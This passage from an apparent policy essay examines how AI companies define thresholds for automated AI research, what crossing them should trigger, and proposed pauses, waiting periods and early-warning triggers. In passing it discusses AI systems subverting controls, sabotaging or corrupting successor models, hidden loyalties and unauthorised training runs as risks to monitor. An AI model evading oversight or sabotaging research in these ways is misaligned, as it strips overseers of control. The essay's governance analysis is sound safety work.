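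OpenAI may have to rely mostly on the backstop. To show that an agent is better than research scientists, it needs good tests of judgement, such as choosing a research direction, and developers find these the hardest to build and score. According to METR's evidence, AI can also double a company's pace while still falling short of people on open-ended work. An agent might therefore not clearly pass the leading test until it had already sped up progress greatly. OpenAI could reduce this problem by adding a lower threshold, such as a doubling over three months, as a sign to start preparing.

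### Measurements that could move sooner

Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose 14 metrics. The more promising ones for early warning track how a company works rather than what it has produced. One is how researchers spend their time. If they switch from writing code to checking the output of AI agents, their calendars will show the change long before a benchmark does. Others are the number of human researchers, the share of spending that goes to computing power instead of salaries, and lists of what AI systems may do without approval.

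Some companies already collect data like this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 18 November 2026, tracks how much the company's staff use AI agents, what the agents cost relative to human labour, where researchers spend their time and how many experiments they run. An earlier OpenAI graph, as dprkay reads it, shows spending on AI use by its heaviest users roughly doubling in five weeks over the summer, to about $7,500 a day for a researcher at the 90th percentile. Spending can rise within days in response to a useful new model, but it can also rise because of enthusiasm, and a researcher who spends twice as much on AI may not make more discoveries.

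For this reason, Chan, Padarath and colleagues recommend reading the metrics together. A company might find that it is using AI for more high-stakes decisions and that more of the AI systems' work is defective. Either finding could be harmless by itself, but together they would be a serious concern. The example concerns what the paper calls the oversight gap, the difference between how much checking AI research needs and how much it gets, which could widen even if AI progress doesn't speed up. Someone who sees automated research as a threat would want to watch this gap at least as closely as AECI. Records of AI systems trying to subvert controls would help to measure it, as would later checks on whether reviewers had caught past errors, although these checks take the most effort.

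Commercial secrecy is an obstacle to all of this, but it can be overcome. The paper suggests that companies report sensitive figures confidentially to governments, with perhaps only industry-wide totals made public. Totals would hide which company was speeding up and, as the revenue figures show, can also suggest an acceleration where there is none. A regulator that saw each company's figures would avoid both problems and wouldn't have to wait for a filing to investors.

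The paper's other main request to companies is to measure whether AI is speeding up safety research as much as capabilities research. In the invented example, whether the safeguards are ready in time depends on the relative speed of the two, which an acceleration factor doesn't measure. Staff surveys and task tests could give a rough estimate if companies reported the results separately for each kind of research. METR had planned to examine a related measure at Anthropic, the division of computing power between capabilities and safety. Anthropic dropped the check midway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion.

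## What crossing the threshold should trigger

According to Zinner, Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met its threshold for automated research and was "evaluating the implications". Those implications depend on whether automated research is a threat in itself or an indicator of other dangers, as the table shows.

| Decision | If automated research is a threat | If it is an indicator |
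|---|---|---|
| Pace of research | Limit it, or pause until safeguards are ready | No limit for its own sake |
| Security | Protect the models that do the research, including from insiders | Bring forward the protection planned for models with weapons or hacking abilities |
| AI systems that do research | Log and restrict what they do | No special controls |
| Tests | Check each new model for sabotage and hidden loyalties | Test for biological and cyber abilities more often |
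| Outsiders | Approve the next training run or internal use | Get results earlier and in more detail |
| End of the measures | When the company can show that it controls the research | When safeguards against the other dangers are ready |

A company could take some of these steps whether it sees automated AI research as a threat in itself or as an early warning. Better protection against theft, for example, would help secure a model that can do AI research today and one with weapons abilities next year. The two views conflict over the pace of research.

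### Pauses and safeguards in existing proposals

Davidson calls for a pause when the pace of software progress doubles, but he exempts companies that already have strong protections. The rule therefore puts little burden on a company that prepared early, and it rewards the preparation that someone who sees the doubling as an early-warning indicator would want.

Clymer and colleagues treat automated research as a threat without asking for a pause. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* recommends four safeguards for companies whose AI agents significantly automate or speed up AI development:

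- **Understanding.** Developers should know the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems, even when AI does the work.
- **Detection.** They should be able to catch AI agents that badly misuse computing power, for example by starting unauthorised training runs.
- **Disclosure.** They should quickly tell their governments about new and potentially catastrophic risks.
- **Security.** They should protect their most important AI software from theft by outsiders or staff.

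Disclosure would be just as useful if automated research were only an indicator. The other three are mainly controls on the research. None directly limits its pace, but the duty to understand could slow it in practice. By Lermen's figures, people could read only about one ten-thousandth of what a large force of automated researchers wrote, so a company that took the duty seriously would sometimes have to wait for its staff to catch up.

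OpenAI's 2025 framework requires stronger security at the High level for self-improvement. At the Critical level, OpenAI has to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. But the halt could come late, since a doubled pace like Anthropic's would fall far short of OpenAI's fivefold test.

Google DeepMind relies more on security and review. Its September 2025 framework recommends tighter security for a model that can automate AI research than for one that only accelerates it. The company also extended its safety case reviews beyond public releases to include large-scale internal use of models that reach either capability level. These reviews examine the argument that a model's risks are acceptable. Reviewing internal use makes sense because the danger could arise before anyone outside the company has used the model.

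### Anthropic's plans and its recommendations

In version 3.4, Anthropic's own plans for automated research are mostly projects. It will log critical AI development, fund "moonshot" security research, assess its models' alignment, and attack its own safeguards to find weaknesses. Its recommendations for the whole industry describe results, such as a convincing argument that even a leading state couldn't use or steal the models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic could complete all its projects and still be unable to make that argument.

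Anthropic had already finished one of these measures. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that on 6 October, five weeks before the determination, the company met its goal of finding ways past its safeguards at least as well as outside participants in its bug bounties, which pay people for finding such weaknesses. Anthropic built an automated system for the job and compared it with bounties that ran from April to September. The comparison concerned filters for biological weapons, so a measure listed under automated research protects against a different threat. Anthropic also finished the measure before the threshold was met, as it should if the threshold is a warning.

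Version 3.4's firmest requirement for models that cross the research threshold ("highly capable" models) is external review. When redactions prevent readers from judging the risk from these models, Anthropic must give at least one outside reviewer a nearly unredacted copy of the Risk Report. It asks the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days on the report's reasoning and conclusions, and on whether the redactions were justified. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company.

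This requires disclosure but not outside approval. A reviewer can tell the public that Anthropic is wrong but can't stop its executives from going ahead. The executives need explicit approval from the board and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust only if their case depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose similar risks anyway.

The review requirement may not apply yet, because Anthropic based the November determination on its overall progress and on models it expects to build, not on any model it already had. Read literally, the policy allows a company to meet the threshold without having a highly capable model. This may not matter much in practice, because Anthropic separately plans to have its Risk Reports reviewed after crossing the threshold, and METR had already reviewed part of the August report. But a company could use this gap to avoid a review.

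### After the determination

Little changed in public at first. Two days after the filing, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic updated that page on 2 December, but version 3.4, from July, was still the current policy.

Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) traces the plan to a roadmap of 19 October, three weeks before the determination, so the plan wasn't a response to the determination. In the roadmap, Anthropic suggested that rules against deploying dangerous models may also need to address the pace of development. If Anthropic decides not to publish the framework, it will explain why.

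*The MisAnthropic Statement* was published on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. It accuses the company of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could concentrate power and escape human control, and concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised the statement, according to *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026). The signatories include the economist Oliver Hart and the computer scientist Judea Pearl, but also Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible.

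The Future of Life Institute published its own condemnation the same day, with a version of the joint statement that differs from the one on the statement's website. The institute's version calls for curbing Anthropic's political influence. The joint statement doesn't specify what Anthropic should do about its research, but the institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, wants the company to stop pursuing recursive self-improvement immediately and to push for laws that would make its competitors stop too.

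One of the coalition's charges concerns what a threshold should trigger. The Center for AI Safety says that Anthropic weakened its policy in February by dropping its unilateral commitments to pause. Anthropic acknowledges the change but argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It says it would still "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer, which is much weaker than a commitment.

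Anthropic seems not to have replied to the statement directly, but twelve days later its chief executive defended the strategy that the signatories attack. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic's "Race to the Top" means showing that responsible practices are possible so that rivals copy them, not building safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He concedes that this works better for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that even the best practices Anthropic is racing towards are "woefully inadequate", so encouraging others to run both races is a bad trade-off.

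According to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next-generation model by at least six weeks to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. It could extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January. Dozens of technical staff had moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 others were to follow. Anthropic would also try waiting 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making future models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

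One would expect these measures from a company that regards automated research as a threat. But Amodei described the delay as proactive, and neither Nolan nor Lotz reports any connection with the threshold. Amodei's argument for going slower also fits the indicator view. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wanted to slow the growth of AI abilities so that work on preventing the risks "has time to keep up".

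### How much time the measures buy

The AI Futures Project ran the measures through its model of AI progress. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports the results, which are medians with wide uncertainty. The six-week training delay would postpone dangerous abilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. If Anthropic kept up the 14-day waiting period throughout the rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

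The training delay buys so little time because research continues. Anthropic's staff can keep improving their methods while they wait, so the next model starts late but starts from a better position. In the invented example, where safeguards take nine months and a doubled pace leaves six, the difference is large:

six weeks with no capability research: 6 + 1.5 = 7.5 months left

a three-day delay: about 6.1 months left.

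To finish in time, work on the safeguards would have to go only 1.2 times as fast as usual with a complete stop, but almost 1.5 times as fast with a three-day delay.

Still, Lifland's figure measures when dangerous abilities arrive, whereas Anthropic's stated aim was to protect one particular model. For that aim, six extra weeks of security work before the model exists count in full. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay may well cost Anthropic sales, but if its research slips by only a few days, its technical lead shouldn't shrink by much more than that.

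A waiting period instead interrupts the feedback loop in which each model helps build the next. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview came out 61 days apart. If models that advance the frontier finished training at that interval, a 14-day wait would keep researchers on the older model for just under a quarter of the time, and a 90-day wait would always keep them at least one model behind.

Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. He aims to prevent what he calls "full RSI", in which AI systems build their own successors, one after another, without human intervention or understanding. Lifland estimates that such a wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. He calls this helpful but too short. His estimate generously assumes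 that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

### A free crossing or an unjustified pause

Someone who regards automated research as a threat can object that the indicator view lets developers cross a line without consequence. The events of November seem to support this. Anthropic's determination changed a paragraph in a filing, and the company voluntarily took the costly measures almost three weeks later. Even then, investors didn't seem to mind the delay, since Anthropic's shares opened about 7% higher after the announcement.

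Anthropic officially classes automated research as a threat. Crossing the threshold required little of the company because it had made few binding commitments about what would follow. That can happen whether automated research is treated as a threat or as an indicator. A company could also attach strict commitments to an indicator. For example, it could promise that once AI progress doubled in speed, it wouldn't start a larger training run until its filters for novel biological agents were working. Outsiders could check this fairly easily, whereas a promise to keep research "under control" is much more open to dispute.

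The opposite objection is that the threat view imposes severe measures without identifying a harm. This objection is weak against most of the measures, because they address specific harms. Monitoring AI researchers guards against a model that corrupts its successors, and limits on insiders guard against a coup. Both make sense even if speed is not harmful in itself.

A pause is harder to justify because measurements of acceleration are so imprecise. If a rule required nothing at a factor of 1.97 and a full stop at 2, measurement error could decide whether the company had to stop. The company would also have a strong reason to report the lower number.

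The length of a pause depends on what it is for. A company waiting for a particular safeguard can work out how long it needs. In the invented example, three months with no capability research would close the gap between the nine months of work and the six months available. Lifland and his colleagues want a much longer pause. They would pause AI research as soon as possible, use the time to negotiate an international slowdown, and continue only slowly if China refused. They think making the risk very small would take many years, because nobody is close to knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI.

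That proposal does name a harm, the loss of control over such a system, but it gives no date by which the safeguard might be ready. Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first, and he believes the right choices can make the risks very small. The two sides therefore disagree more about how hard alignment is than about whether automated research is a threat.

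### An early trigger and several later ones

A company could avoid choosing between the two views by setting an early trigger for preparation and later triggers, each tied to a named harm, for stronger measures. Anthropic comes close to proposing this when it says that it "may be sensible" to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards. OpenAI's High and Critical levels have a similar structure, but both measure research ability, while the later triggers in the design below depend on the harm. The figure of 1.5 is only illustrative.

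| Trigger | Harm it addresses | Response |
|---|---|---|
| AI progress reaches 1.5 times its baseline rate | Any danger that arrives sooner than expected | Test more often, start the slowest safeguards, give outside reviewers the full evidence |
| AI systems produce safety-critical work faster than the company can check it | A misaligned model corrupts its successors | Hold back new AI-built models from research until the checks catch up |
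| AI systems can replace the human researchers who might refuse improper orders | A coup by the company's leaders | Put logs and access rights under people whom the leaders can't overrule |
| A weapons or hacking ability is closer than its safeguards | An attack with a model's help | Delay training or release until the safeguards work |

The early trigger has to come well before the danger. The amount of progress a company gets through while it notices the speedup and prepares is

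buffer needed = pace × (time to notice + time to prepare).

If a company takes four months to declare a doubling, about as long as Anthropic may have taken, and nine months to build its safeguards, it needs

2 × (4 + 9) = 26 months of progress at the baseline rate.

If it notices within a month and AI tools cut the preparation to six months, it needs a buffer of 2 × (1 + 6) = 14 months. A company that set its buffer at nine months, because the safeguards take nine months at the normal pace, would be badly late in both cases.

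A low early trigger will cause false alarms, which are tolerable if the response is cheap. A cheap response also gives a company less reason to argue about whether it has crossed the line. Anthropic and METR could have disagreed about 1.97 and 2 without delaying any preparation, because both figures are well above 1.5. The slow safeguards may be expensive, but a company will probably need them eventually, so a false alarm mostly means paying for them early.

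The greater weakness is that triggers tied to named harms will miss a harm nobody has thought of. A waiting period could serve as a backstop, because it gives people time to test a new model whatever the danger turns out to be. It also slows the feedback loop, so it would be useful under either view. Two weeks is probably too short. Anthropic allows outside reviewers 30 days to comment on a Risk Report, and METR spent eleven weeks on its assessment. A wait of 60 to 90 days would leave time for a serious outside review before the model started helping to build the next one.

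A company can adopt the early trigger alone, because testing and preparation barely slow it down. The stronger responses are harder to keep to while rivals carry on. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, describes this competitive pressure and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI development. The signatories, who include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked for the ability to slow down, not for an immediate slowdown, so meeting their request would be a kind of early preparation by governments.

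Amodei would go further and let the government block the release or internal use of models that pose an unacceptable risk. Lifland supports this, but warns that officials would have to make contested judgements because the science of risk assessment is still poor. The same problem affects any trigger that depends on whether safeguards are good enough. Lifland prefers to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, which would slow progress without anyone having to decide whether safeguards are adequate. A cap would also restrict harmless research, and somebody would have to verify that companies were obeying it. It makes most sense if AI progress is likely to accelerate too much for people to build safeguards against one danger at a time.
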